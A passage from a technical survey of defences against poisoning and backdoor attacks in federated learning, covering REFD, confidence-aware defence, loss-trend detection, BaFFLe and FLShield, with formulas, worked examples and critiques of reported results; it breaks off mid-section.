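But SafeFL itself depends on an update-based filter. During the first 25 rounds, the server has no artificial examples yet, so it clusters the local models by their parameters and builds each global model from the largest cluster. If malicious models get into that cluster, they influence the examples that the server later uses to test them. Replacing K-means, which sorts points into a fixed number of groups, with the mean-shift algorithm at this stage lowered detection accuracy under the trimmed-mean attack from 1.00 to 0.79.

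Accuracy also depends on the number of artificial examples. When an untargeted attack and a distributed backdoor took place at once, the clustering version's accuracy was 0.72 with ten examples and 0.98 with 150. The server makes the examples only once, from an early stage of training. They apparently remain useful, since Dou and colleagues found that malicious models still had much higher losses in round 750.

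### Scoring predictions without labels

Computing a loss requires correct labels, but the server can measure some features of a model's predictions without them. REFD, a defence that Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) propose in *Fabricated Flips*, checks whether a model favours some classes over others and how confident its predictions are. The server needs a reference set of real images with the same number from every class. Huang and colleagues assume that these images are correctly labelled, which lets the server balance the set, but REFD's score doesn't use the labels.

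They designed REFD against two attacks of their own that require no real training data. One trains on artificial images that the global model finds ambiguous, and the resulting local model makes predictions with low confidence. The other pushes the model towards a randomly chosen class. The score has a part for each:

Balance B = 1 / (standard deviation of the number of images assigned to each class)

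Confidence V = average probability that the model gives its preferred class

Score D = 2BV / (B + V)

If every class receives the same number of images, B is 1. The formula for D gives both parts equal weight, but a server can change the weights. The server then rejects the models with the lowest scores, and the number it rejects depends on the expected number of attackers.

Suppose the server tests four models on 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. The first model assigns 90 images to each of five classes and 110 to each of the others, so the standard deviation is 10. The second assigns 190 to one class and 90 to each of the rest, which gives 30:

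| Model | Standard deviation | B | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 0.100 | 0.80 | 0.178 |
| Biased by an attacker | 30 | 0.033 | 0.90 | 0.064 |
| Unsure because of an attacker | 10 | 0.100 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Honest, with uneven data | 30 | 0.033 | 0.80 | 0.064 |

The biased model scores clearly lower than the first honest model. The unsure model's score is much closer to the honest model's, although its confidence is less than half as high. D is mostly determined by the smaller of its two parts, and B is small whenever the class counts vary by more than a few images. With 10,000 images, the counts would typically vary more, and confidence would matter even less. The last row also shows that an honest client with many images of one class can have the same score as an attacker.

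REFD worked well on uneven data. Huang and colleagues compared it with Bulyan, an update-based rule that combines Krum with a trimmed mean, at several degrees of unevenness and with 20% of the clients malicious. On the most uneven Fashion-MNIST data, the final model with REFD was more than 70% accurate under the first attack and nearly 75% under the second, compared with only about 40% with Bulyan. REFD had almost no advantage when all clients had similar data. The server rejected just two models per round, so occasionally rejecting an honest client's model may have done little harm.

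REFD's results against other attacks were mixed. It was the best defence tested against an attack that slightly shifts the average of the honest updates, and second best against the attack of Fang and colleagues. It was weaker than other defences against Min-Max, which keeps each malicious update within the range of distances found among honest ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that Min-Max has little effect on balance or confidence, and recommend combining REFD with other defences.

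A score without labels can also miss some attacks. If an attacker teaches the model to label all dogs as cats and all cats as dogs, every class still receives the same number of images, and the model may be just as confident as before. B and V would not change, even though the model is wrong about a fifth of the images.

### Relying on figures from the clients

The clients do have labelled data, so the server could simply ask them how well their models perform. In the confidence-aware defence of Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024), presented in *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense*, each client computes a confidence score on its own training data and sends it to the server along with the model. Despite its name, the score comes from the loss. For a training example with loss L, it is:

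σ = exp(−W(½ max(−2/e, (L − ln C) / λ)))

C is the number of classes, λ is an adjustable setting, and W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x·eˣ. A higher loss gives a lower score. With ten classes and λ set to 1, an example with a loss of 4 scores 0.60, and one with a loss of 2.30, the loss from guessing, scores 1. At these settings, every example with a loss below about 1.57 gets the maximum score of 2.72, whether the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.25 or 0.99. The score therefore mainly reflects examples that the model gets badly wrong.

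The client averages the scores of all its examples. The server rescales these averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and uses K-means to divide the clients into two groups. It discards the group with lower scores and combines the remaining models, giving more weight to clients with more data and higher scores.

Because the server keeps the more confident group whatever its size, this defence does not need an honest majority. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, up to three-quarters of them malicious. The table shows the global model's accuracy in percent under Min-Max and under an attack that shuffles the training labels at random:

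| Malicious clients | Min-Max, plain averaging | Min-Max, with defence | Shuffled labels, plain averaging | Shuffled labels, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55.4 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| 50% | 19.0 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 64.3 |
| 75% | 16.7 | 57.0 | 50.5 | 57.7 |

The defence helped greatly against Min-Max but much less against label shuffling, because plain averaging already worked fairly well under label shuffling until most clients were malicious.

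These results depend on malicious clients reporting their scores truthfully. For attacks on the parameters, Li and colleagues computed each score by running the model on the client's training data before the client sent the model to the server. A real attacker could compute the score from an honest model and then submit a different model, or make up a high score. The server has no data to check the score. A client that flips labels could go undetected even if it reported its score truthfully, since a client that consistently relabels dogs as cats may fit its false labels well and have a low loss on them.

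Dividing the clients into two groups also causes errors, because the server always discards at least one client unless all scores are identical. Suppose that all the clients are honest and that four of them have average scores of 2.60, 2.61, 2.69 and 2.70, where 2.60 is the lowest score of the round and 2.70 the highest. Rescaling turns these into 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and the server discards at least the first two clients.

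A server can also watch how a client's reported loss changes over time. Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, have each client report its average training loss in every round. The server computes the relative change:

Change = |loss now − loss in the previous round| / (loss in the previous round + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.60 is a change of 25%, and a jump from 0.60 to 2.40 is a change of 300%. The server flags a client if the change exceeds an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning, or if it is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which may indicate a free-rider. A flagged client stays in training with a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds, and every new anomaly restarts the count, so an attacker that alternates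 between good and bad behaviour cannot immediately regain its influence.

The only test was very small, with five clients, one of them malicious, training on MNIST for 20 rounds. Final accuracy was 0.84 with the defence and 0.41 with plain averaging. The attack that Bhaskar and colleagues describe does not by itself explain the second figure, because the malicious client falsifies its reported loss and plain averaging does not use reported losses. Either the client damaged the model in some other way, or the low accuracy had a different cause.

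The experiment also favours the detector, because the false reports contained the abrupt jumps it is designed to detect. In Bhaskar and colleagues' method, the server never runs the model to check the reported loss. An attacker could therefore submit a poisoned update and report a loss that falls smoothly from round to round, and neither threshold would flag it.

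## Tracking the shared model's errors from round to round

Most of the detectors in the previous section run each client's model separately, which secure aggregation prevents. Andreina and colleagues' BaFFLe (Backdoor detection via Feedback-based Federated Learning) tests only the global model. It checks whether the model's errors changed much more in the latest round than in earlier rounds, which may mean that someone poisoned the latest round.

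A server with labelled data could make this comparison alone, but BaFFLe relies mainly on the clients, whose data are more varied, and lets them vote on each new model. A US patent filed in October 2019, *Thwarting model poisoning in federated learning* (2023), describes the same combination of per-class error analysis and client feedback.

### From a new model to a vote

Each round of BaFFLe has five steps:

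1. The server combines the clients' updates into a new global model, as usual.
2. It picks n clients at random as validators and sends each of them the new model and the last ℓ + 1 models it accepted. The number ℓ is the look-back window.
3. Each validator runs all these models on its own data and computes the source-focused and target-focused error of every class. It then subtracts each model's errors from those of the model before it. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers for each pair of successive models.
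4. The validator checks whether the newest set of 20 numbers is unusual compared with the earlier ones, and sends the server a single vote, "clean" or "poisoned".
5. If at least q validators vote "poisoned", the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one. The number q is the quorum.

If some validators do not answer, the server can accept the model by default unless q of the others reject it.

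The comparison assumes that the earlier models were clean. Andreina and colleagues describe a process of bootstrapping trust, in which the first accepted models serve as the standard for the next ones, which then become part of the standard. If a poisoned model is accepted, it becomes part of the standard too, and later validators treat the change it caused as normal.

BaFFLe is compatible with secure aggregation because validators test only the global model, and each reveals just one bit of information about its own data. But validators learn more than ordinary clients. An ordinary client sees the global model only in the rounds it joins, whereas a validator can compare successive models in the history to work out each round's combined update.

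The same clients can validate and train. A client first tests the global model from the previous round, and trains it further only if it looks clean. This saves a round of communication, but the server gets the verdict on each model one round late. Möllering, who proposed this arrangement in her thesis, suggests treating clients that reject the model as dropouts from secure aggregation. With ten validators and a quorum of five, four clients can reject a model that the server still accepts. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues tolerates losing at most a third of clients, which is fewer than four in ten, so the server would need a lower quorum or a more tolerant protocol.

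### The Local Outlier Factor

A validator needs a rule for deciding when a change is unusual. BaFFLe uses the Local Outlier Factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. Each point is one set of error changes. For a point a and its k nearest neighbours b, the calculation is:

Reach from a to b = the larger of (distance from a to b) and (distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbour)

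Density of a = 1 / (average reach from a to its k nearest neighbours)

Outlier factor of a = (average density of the k nearest neighbours) / (density of a)

A factor near 1 means the point is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. A factor of 3 means the area around the point is a third as dense as the areas around its neighbours. Defining the reach as the larger of two distances keeps the factor from fluctuating among points that are close together.

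Suppose a validator has the 300 test images from the earlier three-class example and tracks only two numbers, the change in how many cars the model mislabels and the change in how many non-bird images it labels as birds. The outlier factor is a ratio, so the validator can use image counts instead of percentages. Four earlier rounds gave the changes (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and k is 2. Each point's two nearest neighbours are at a distance of 2, so its density is 1/2.

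The backdoor in that example caused six more errors on cars and eight more images wrongly labelled as birds. The nearest earlier points to (6, 8) are (1, 1), at a distance of 8.6, and (−1, 1), at 9.9. The average reach is therefore 9.25, and the outlier factor is 9.25/2, or about 4.6. The table compares this with two changes that honest training might cause:

| Newest change | Average reach | Outlier factor | Vote |
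|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), honest | 2.00 | 1.0 | Clean |
| (3, 1), honest | 2.41 | 1.2 | Poisoned |
| (6, 8), backdoor | 9.25 | 4.6 | Poisoned |

The votes depend on a threshold, which in BaFFLe is the average outlier factor of the last few accepted models. In the example, these factors were 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, so the threshold is 1.06. If six of the other nine validators also vote "poisoned" after the backdoor attack, the total is seven votes, which exceeds the quorum of five, so the server discards the model.

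The factor does not depend on whether errors increased or decreased. A change of (−6, −8), which is a large improvement, also scores 4.6. After a missed attack, an honest round that removes the backdoor's side effects may therefore look as unusual as the attack did.

Real validators work with more numbers, which makes a small change harder to detect. Suppose there are ten classes, and each of the 20 numbers varies independently between clean rounds with the same standard deviation s. Two clean changes are then typically √40 × s, or 6.3s, apart. A backdoor that shifts one source-focused and one target-focused error by 3s each raises this distance to √58 × s, or 7.6s. The newest point is only about 20% further from the others, although each shift would be conspicuous on its own. An attack that flips a whole class causes a far larger shift and should be easy to find.

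### Why the validators vote

Andreina and colleagues mostly used a window of 20 in their tests. With that window, a validator scores a change against the 14 changes before it, using the ten nearest, and takes the threshold from the last five accepted updates.

An average is a strict threshold because, even without an attack, the newest factor should resemble the five earlier ones and will often exceed their average, perhaps in nearly half of all rounds. But with the same window, the server testing alone flagged only 11% to 19% of clean CIFAR-10 models. The program that produced the results may therefore have applied a looser rule than the published one.

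The published algorithm also contains an indexing error. It numbers the newest change ℓ + 1 but compares the outlier factor of change ℓ with the threshold. Followed literally, it would test the last accepted model again instead of the new one. The paper's text makes clear that Andreina and colleagues meant the newest change.

Voting makes it possible to use validators who raise many false alarms. If each of ten validators wrongly flags 19% of clean models, and their mistakes are independent, at least five will flag the same clean model in only 2.7% of rounds. If each wrongly flags 15%, this falls to 1%. The mistakes are not fully independent, because all validators test the same model, and an honest update that changes it a great deal may cause many false alarms at once.

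The votes can also reveal an attack that some validators have too few images to notice, because only q validators need to notice it.

### How many lying validators the quorum tolerates

Malicious validators can vote "clean" to protect a poisoned model or "poisoned" to block an honest one. Suppose m of the n validators are malicious and the honest ones never make mistakes. The quorum must then be greater than m, so that the malicious validators cannot block a clean model by themselves, and no greater than n − m, so that the honest ones can reject a poisoned model by themselves.

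Honest validators do make mistakes, because some have too little suitable data. Andreina and colleagues use the letter ρ for the share who err in some formulas and for the share who judge correctly in others. In the formulas below, w is always the share of honest validators who err. If this share is the same for clean and poisoned models, the conditions become:

A clean model passes if m + w(n − m) < q

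A poisoned model fails if (1 − w)(n − m) ≥ q

A suitable quorum can exist only if the left side of the first condition is smaller than the left side of the second:

m + w(n − m) < (1 − w)(n − m)

Solving for m gives the strict limit on the number of malicious validators:

m < n(1 − 2w) / (2 − 2w)

With ten validators and 40% of the honest ones erring, m must be less than 10 × 0.2 / 1.2, or 1.67, so the server can tolerate only one malicious validator. If half of the honest validators err, it can tolerate none.

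When Andreina and colleagues estimate how many malicious validators BaFFLe can withstand, they use a looser condition. It requires only that the honest validators who recognise a poisoned model outnumber the malicious ones:

m < (1 − w)(n − m), which gives m < n(1 − w) / (2 − w)

For the same ten validators, the limit is 6/1.6, or 3.75, so the server can tolerate three. The difference comes from honest validators' mistakes on clean models. The strict condition assumes that 40% of honest validators flag a clean model and 40% miss a poisoned one. The looser condition leaves out the term w(n − m) for clean models, so it assumes that honest validators miss attacks but never raise false alarms.

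The truth is probably in between. The table keeps the share of missed attacks at 40% and varies the share of false alarms:

| Honest validators who flag a clean model | Limit on m | Malicious validators tolerated | Quorum needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67 | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 2.86 | 2 | 4 |
| 0% | 3.75 | 3 | 4 |

Tolerating more than one malicious validator therefore requires a quorum of four, while Andreina and colleagues used five by default. With a quorum of five and three malicious validators, an average of 4.2 of the seven honest ones (60%) would vote against a poisoned model, fewer than the five needed. The three malicious validators could also block a clean model if at least two honest ones raised false alarms. If each honest validator independently raised a false alarm in 19% of clean rounds, the malicious validators could block the model in 40% of those rounds.

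The limits apply to the validators in a single round, and the number of malicious ones varies because the server picks validators at random. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten validators, more than one will be malicious in 26% of rounds and more than three in just under 1%. If 20 clients are malicious, more than three validators will be malicious in 11% of rounds. None of the tests that Andreina and colleagues report includes validators who lie, so the calculation is the only evidence for these limits.

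### Results on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST

Andreina and colleagues used 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 3,550 for FEMNIST, with an uneven mix of classes in each client's data. Ten clients trained and ten validated in each round. In the main test, the model had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds and was over 90% accurate. After 20 more clean rounds to build a history, a single malicious client used model replacement in rounds 30, 35 and 40, and the test ended after round 50. They repeated the test five times.

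On CIFAR-10, the attacker planted a backdoor for cars in front of a striped background. On FEMNIST, it made the model assign one whole class to another, which is label flipping rather than a backdoor in the usual sense. The source class was the one for which the attacker had the most data. Choosing that class makes the attack stronger, but it also produces the kind of error that a per-class test measures best.

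They tested voting by clients, testing by the server alone, and voting by both. For CIFAR-10, the server held 10%, 5% or 1% of the data, and for FEMNIST an even smaller share. Each range below covers three ways of dividing the data, with a quorum of five wherever clients voted:

| Dataset | Window | Tester | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Clients | 0.007–0.021 | 0–0.1 |
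| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Server | 0.164–0.193 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Both | 0.021–0.036 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | Clients | 0.021–0.029 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | Server | 0.114–0.193 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | Both | 0.029–0.043 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | Clients | 0–0.021 | 0.2–0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | Server | 0.021–0.168 | 0–0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | Both | 0–0.032 | 0–0.2 |
| FEMNIST | 10 | All three | 0 | 1 |
| FEMNIST | 20 | Clients | 0 | 0 |
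| FEMNIST | 20 | Server | 0–0.179 | 0 |
| FEMNIST | 20 | Both | 0 | 0 |
| FEMNIST | 30 | Clients | 0 | 0–0.1 |
| FEMNIST | 30 | Server | 0.010–0.220 | 0 |
| FEMNIST | 30 | Both | 0 | 0–0.1 |

With a window of 20, no tester missed an attack on either dataset, although each false negative rate comes from at most 15 attacks. Voting by clients produced far fewer false alarms than testing by the server. More data cannot explain the difference, because the server's false positive rate was 0.136 when it held 1% of the CIFAR-10 data, about as much as an average client. The rate for the ten clients together was 0.029.

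With a window of 30 rounds, the clients missed up to 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Andreina and colleagues suggest that a longer history contains many slightly unusual rounds, so a new unusual round stands out less. They chose a window of 20 for the remaining experiments after seeing these results, so the absence of misses at 20 is partly a result of that choice.

With a window of ten, the testers missed every attack on FEMNIST, which the paper attributes to too short a history. It is still surprising that they missed an entire class changing its label, since such a change should be far from any earlier one. No tester rejected a clean model at this setting either, so the cause seems more likely to be a threshold that no model could exceed, perhaps because of a fault in the calculation, than a lack of sensitivity.

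The quorum mattered less. On CIFAR-10, the false negative rate was close to zero for quorums up to seven, so at least seven of the ten validators usually recognised the attack. Lower quorums caused slightly more false alarms. Andreina and colleagues recommend a quorum between five and seven. On FEMNIST with a window of 20, any quorum from three to nine gave perfect results because all the validators recognised the flipped class.

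These results are much better than those of the earlier version in Möllering's thesis. There, each validator added up the changes in target-focused error and voted against the model if the sum was more than two standard deviations from its average over the last ten rounds. Three votes were enough to reject the model. This method detected 80% of the poisoned rounds and rejected 8% of the clean ones. But Möllering's detector ran almost from the start of training, when the model was still changing quickly, so BaFFLe's better results may be due as much to its well-trained starting model as to the outlier factor.

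### Starting the detector late

The test that started from an untrained model partly checks this. After switching the detector on, Andreina and colleagues had the attacker poison another ten or twelve rounds (the paper gives both numbers) between rounds 530 and 680. BaFFLe missed only one of these attacks, on FEMNIST.

This suggests that the history does not have to be clean from the beginning, since the attacker had also poisoned two rounds before the detector was on. But those two rounds were at least 200 rounds earlier, so neither was in the window when the detector started. The test therefore does not show how BaFFLe would perform with a recently poisoned history. Andreina and colleagues also give no false positive rate for this test, although false alarms are their main reason for not starting the detector sooner.

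### An attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who knows BaFFLe's rules can test a poisoned model before submitting it. In the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker knows the window and the quorum, and trains the model to mislabel only the backdoor images in the attacker's own dataset. The attacker submits an update only if the outlier factor on that dataset stays below the threshold.

It cannot run the same test on the validators' data. A poisoned model may look normal on the attacker's images of cars and still mislabel some cars that other clients have photographed. Andreina and colleagues expected uneven client data to help the defence here, because the attacker's own images say less about everyone else's. The false negative rates were:

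| Data held by clients / server | Attack | Clients | Server | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | Adaptive | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 95% / 5% | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% / 5% | Adaptive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% / 1% | Ordinary | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% / 1% | Adaptive | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |

The clients and server together detected every attack. The server alone missed a third of the adaptive attacks in two of the three settings, so attacks seem to evade a single set of test data more easily. The amount of data does not explain these misses, because the server missed none when it held 5% of the data but a third when it held 10%. The clients alone missed some ordinary attacks in one setting where they detected all the adaptive ones. With so few attacks, these differences may be due to chance.

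The votes were closer than under the ordinary attack. In most cases, at least five of the ten validators voted against the adaptively poisoned model. Andreina and colleagues conclude from this that up to half of the honest validators may be wrong. With a quorum of five, the model would then pass if even one of the five validators who recognise the attack were malicious and voted "clean".

The result also depends on what data the attacker can obtain. An attacker that controls many clients or finds public images similar to the clients' own can test its model on more representative data. The experiment favours the defence because it used one attacking client with its own dataset.

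### The cost of the history

Each validator has to download the history as well as the new model. In the experiments, a model was about 10 MB, so a window of 20 added about 200 MB to each validator's download every round. With ten validators, the server sends about 2 GB per round. Each validator also has to run 22 models on its data, although it doesn't have to train them.

Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce the history to about 20 MB. In the CIFAR-10 set-up, a client takes part in one round out of ten, so it would download about 40 MB over 20 rounds. A client chosen twice within that time could keep the old models and download only the newer ones.

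This saving largely disappears when there are many clients. With the 3,550 clients of the FEMNIST set-up, each takes part about once every 355 rounds, so it would almost always need the whole history. Compression could also affect detection if it alters the models slightly, because a validator with few images bases its vote on a few changed predictions.

The thesis used a shorter history of ten models, which still made the server's messages 11 times as large. Training took about as long as without the defence, but Möllering ran the simulation on two servers, where sending a model takes far less time than over a mobile connection.

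### Can an attacker halt training?

Rejecting the global model also discards the work of every honest client in that round, so Kabir and colleagues object that an attacker could halt training. Training would stall if the validators recognised an attack and rejected the model in every round, so the attacker doesn't need to deceive or control any of them.

How often this happens depends on how many malicious clients the server picks. The following table assumes that it picks ten of 100 clients at random, that every malicious client poisons its update whenever it can, and that BaFFLe detects every attack without rejecting any clean model:

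| Malicious clients | Rounds rejected | Rounds accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% |

With ten malicious clients, training takes three times as many rounds. Larger rounds worsen the problem because they are more likely to include an attacker. If 1% of a very large population is malicious and each round includes 300 clients, 95% of rounds will contain at least one attacker.

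Möllering's experiments show that frequent rejection can harm a model. Her detectors rejected too many clean rounds at some settings, and the final accuracy fell below the usual 78%:

| Tester | Clean rounds rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 8% | 78% |
| Clients | 31% | 54% |
| Server | 82% | 69% |
| Server | 91% | 47% |

Rejecting 8% of the clean rounds did no visible harm. Higher rejection rates did not always do more damage, since accuracy was lower when the detector rejected 31% than when it rejected 82%. The accuracy figures are averages over several runs, and a few runs that stalled early may have lowered some of them. Which rounds the detector rejects may also matter, because a detector that looks for large changes in the errors may discard the rounds in which the model improves most.

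Malicious validators can also halt training by voting against clean models, and Andreina and colleagues use the quorum to counter this. The quorum does not help against a client that poisons its update in every round, because the honest validators are then right to reject the model. The stated aim of Andreina and colleagues is to detect a backdoor so that the honest participants can react, which is more modest than keeping training uninterrupted.

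Without a detector, a client that can poison every round could plant its backdoor or ruin the model outright. With BaFFLe, the server at least keeps the last model it accepted. An attacker who wants a working backdoor gains nothing from a rejected round, so the objection applies mainly to attackers who want to prevent training altogether. BaFFLe does make that easier, because a modest backdoor in one update is enough to cancel the whole round, and secure aggregation prevents the server from identifying the client to exclude.

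To keep the honest clients' work, the server would have to remove only the malicious contribution. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and Miettinen, 2022) still relies on clients' feedback, but on individual models. The method examines neurons in the models' hidden layers and removes poisoned models in several passes. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) also uses other participants to detect backdoors, but in decentralised learning, where participants exchange models with their neighbours instead of through a central server.

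## Asking clients to test one another's models

BaFFLe has to discard a whole round because its validators see only the global model. If clients tested each contribution separately, the server could drop the bad ones and keep the rest, without needing test data of its own. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) proposed an early defence of this kind in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*.

### Small groups and yes-or-no reports

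Having every client test every update would take too much communication. The server therefore shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and sends each group's model to a few randomly chosen clients, none of whom contributed to it. These testers run the model on their own data and report, for each class, whether the model still classifies it correctly. Zhao and colleagues decided against numerical scores because a malicious tester could report an arbitrarily high score for a poisoned model.

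The server then reduces a group's weight in the average according to the number of testers who object. If e clients test the model, r of them object, and v is the weight after a single objection, their formula simplifies to:

Weight = max(v(1 − 4(r − 1)² / (e − 2)²), 0)

With v set to 0.5, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, the weights are:

| Testers who object | Weight with 3 testers | Weight with 10 testers |
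|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 4 | – | 0.22 |
| 5 or more | – | 0 |

The formula cannot apply when nobody objects, because with three testers it would again give a weight of zero. Presumably the group then keeps its full weight. In a test with ten groups, one with a working backdoor, a weight of 0.75 did not stop the attack, but a weight of 0.5 reduced backdoor accuracy to about 15%.

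Testing small groups makes a scaled-up update easier to notice. Suppose 50 clients take part and an attacker multiplies its update by 50 to replace the global model. In a group of five, the server divides that update by only five, so the update is ten times too large and ruins the group's ordinary predictions. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, an attacker who scaled by ten did well on both the ordinary task and the backdoor only when the group had exactly ten members. The attacker can use a smaller factor to suit the group, but this also reduces its influence on the global model.

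If ten of 100 participating clients are malicious and clients are randomly divided into groups of ten, only 33% of the groups will be free of malicious updates, and 63% of the honest clients will share a group with an attacker. The server would therefore discard most of the honest clients' updates even if the testers made no mistakes.

Testers can also lie. In the same setting, Zhao and colleagues put the chance that a poisoned group goes to three malicious testers at 0.03%. But two malicious testers are enough to save a poisoned group from removal, since the third tester's objection only halves the group's weight. For a group with one poisoned update, the chance of getting at least two malicious testers is 2.6%. Sabotaging honest groups is easier, because 30% of clean groups will have at least one malicious tester, who can halve the group's weight.

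When the clients' data are uneven, each client first reports to the server which classes it has enough examples of, such as more than 100 pictures of cars, and the server chooses testers that can cover every class. The method requires sending fewer models than BaFFLe. With ten groups and three testers each, the server sends 30 models per round, about 110 MB in one of the experiments, while BaFFLe sends 22 models to each of ten validators.

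A more serious weakness is that the testers check only whether the model classifies ordinary data correctly. When Rieger and colleagues, who developed CrowdGuard, tried this defence against a backdoor trained to preserve ordinary accuracy, backdoor accuracy was 100%.

### What validators can learn and falsify

Kabir and colleagues describe two problems with letting clients test individual models. A malicious client can use a model it is testing to reconstruct another client's training data, and it can send the server false results. False results are hard to recognise because honest clients with different data may also disagree.

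In the reconstruction attack, called gradient inversion, the attacker starts with a random image, calculates what update it would have produced, and adjusts the image until that update matches the real one. Zhao and colleagues try to prevent this by adding random noise to the group models, which caused no significant loss of accuracy when the variance of the noise was below 0.003. Rieger and colleagues object that the right amount of noise is hard to choose, because too little doesn't protect the data and too much distorts the test.

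FLShield, the defence of Kabir and colleagues, has validators test blends of several clients' models instead. Each round has eight steps:

1. The clients train their local models and send them to the server.
2. The server blends them into representative models.
3. Validators measure how each representative model changes the loss on every class.
4. The server removes any validator's report that differs too much from the others.
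5. It ranks the representative models by their worst class and keeps the top half.
6. It looks up which local models went into the ones it kept.
7. It clips the updates of those local models, which means shortening any that are unusually long.
8. It averages the clipped updates and adds the result to the old global model.

### Blending similar updates

FLShield differs from Zhao and colleagues' defence in that it blends updates that resemble each other, so that honest updates mostly end up with honest ones. There are two versions. The cluster version sorts the updates into groups with K-means and averages each group. The one-to-one version makes a separate blend for every client, which takes more computation but lets the server judge each client individually. For a client with update ω, the blend is:

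E = G + (1 − τ)ω + τ(Σ aᵤu / Σ aᵤ)

aᵤ = max(0, cosine similarity of ω and u) / (length of u)

G is the old global model, u is another client's update, and τ is the share of the blend that comes from the other clients' updates. Updates that point away from the client's own update, ω, contribute nothing, and dividing by the length keeps a scaled-up update from dominating the blend. Suppose there are three other updates of equal length, with cosine similarities to ω of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.3. With τ at 75%, the value Kabir and colleagues use, the client's own update makes up 25% of the blend and the others make up 60%, 15% and 0%.

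Blending mattered for detection as well as privacy. When Kabir and colleagues set τ to zero, so that validators tested the local models directly, the defence failed. They attribute this to each local model being trained on narrow data, which makes even an honest client's model perform poorly on other clients' examples.

Blending updates made clients' images harder to reconstruct in tests by Kabir and colleagues. They tried to reconstruct 50 CIFAR-10 images and measured how much the results differed from the originals, with 0 meaning identical. The best reconstruction from a single client's update scored between 0.09 and 0.13, depending on what the attacker knew, while the best from a cluster blend scored between 0.45 and 0.53. But they attacked only one blend at a time. The one-to-one version produces 25 different mixtures of the same 25 updates, so colluding validators who obtained all 25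 mixtures and worked out the proportions could in principle recover the individual updates. In the cluster version, a client with unusual data may end up alone in a cluster, and its "blend" would then be its own model.

FLShield also depends partly on the geometry of the updates, because blending separates honest from malicious clients only if honest updates resemble each other more than they resemble malicious ones. This was true on average in Kabir and colleagues' label-flipping tests, even with uneven data, but not for the attack in *PoCQ* that imitates honest updates. In that attack, the malicious updates were closer to the reference direction than the honest ones.

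### Ranking the models by their worst class

Each validator receives the old global model G and a representative model E, and computes for each class i:

Loss improvement on class i = (mean loss of G on class i) − (mean loss of E on class i)

If the mean loss on dogs rises from 0.60 with the old model to 0.69 with the new one, the improvement is −0.09. A validator uses 10 to 30 examples per class and leaves blank any class for which it has fewer than 10. The server estimates the missing values from the rest of the data, removes outlying reports, averages the rest, and uses the lowest class average as the model's score.

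Suppose that the server has four representative models and three classes. Model C comes mostly from clients who relabel dogs as birds, and model D from clients who plant a backdoor in cars. After averaging the honest reports, the server has:

| Model | Car | Bird | Dog | Mean | Worst class | Rank by worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 |
| B, honest | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
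| C, label flipping | 0.13 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 4 |
| D, backdoor | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 3 |

The server keeps A and B. Ranking the models by their mean would have put C first, because its improvement on cars and birds outweighs the damage to dogs. Damage to one class is even harder to detect from the mean when there are more classes. Across ten classes, a loss increase of 0.09 on one class lowers the mean by only 0.009, which may be less than the ordinary difference between two honest models. An untargeted attack damages every class, so checking the worst class detects it too.

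Kabir and colleagues compared the two scores on CIFAR-10, with 40% of the clients relabelling automobiles as trucks. When the server used the worst-class score, it detected all the malicious updates, and recall on automobiles was 83.6%, the same as with an ideal server that removes every malicious update. When it used the mean, it detected about 81% of the malicious updates, and recall was 73.0%.

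Keeping the top half also means rejecting honest models. In the label-flipping tests, the one-to-one version kept 86.7% of the honest updates. This fits a round with 25 clients, ten of them malicious, in which the server keeps 13 models and so must reject two of the 15 honest ones. If nobody attacked, it would reject 12 honest models every round. The rejected models are those that do worst on some class, and Kabir and colleagues suggest that leaving them out can improve the global model. But as with loss-based rejection, a client with unusual data could permanently lose its influence.

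After choosing the representative models, the server returns to the original updates because even a good blend contains some malicious material. When Kabir and colleagues averaged the chosen blends directly, malicious clients contributed only 8.6% of the result, but backdoor accuracy was 51%. Using the original updates instead reduced backdoor accuracy to 0.43%.

### Loss improvement against counted labels

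The test most relevant to misclassification-based detection replaced the loss with accuracy. Kabir and colleagues kept the rest of the one-to-one version the same but had validators report the change in accuracy on each class. They again tested it on CIFAR-10 with label flipping:

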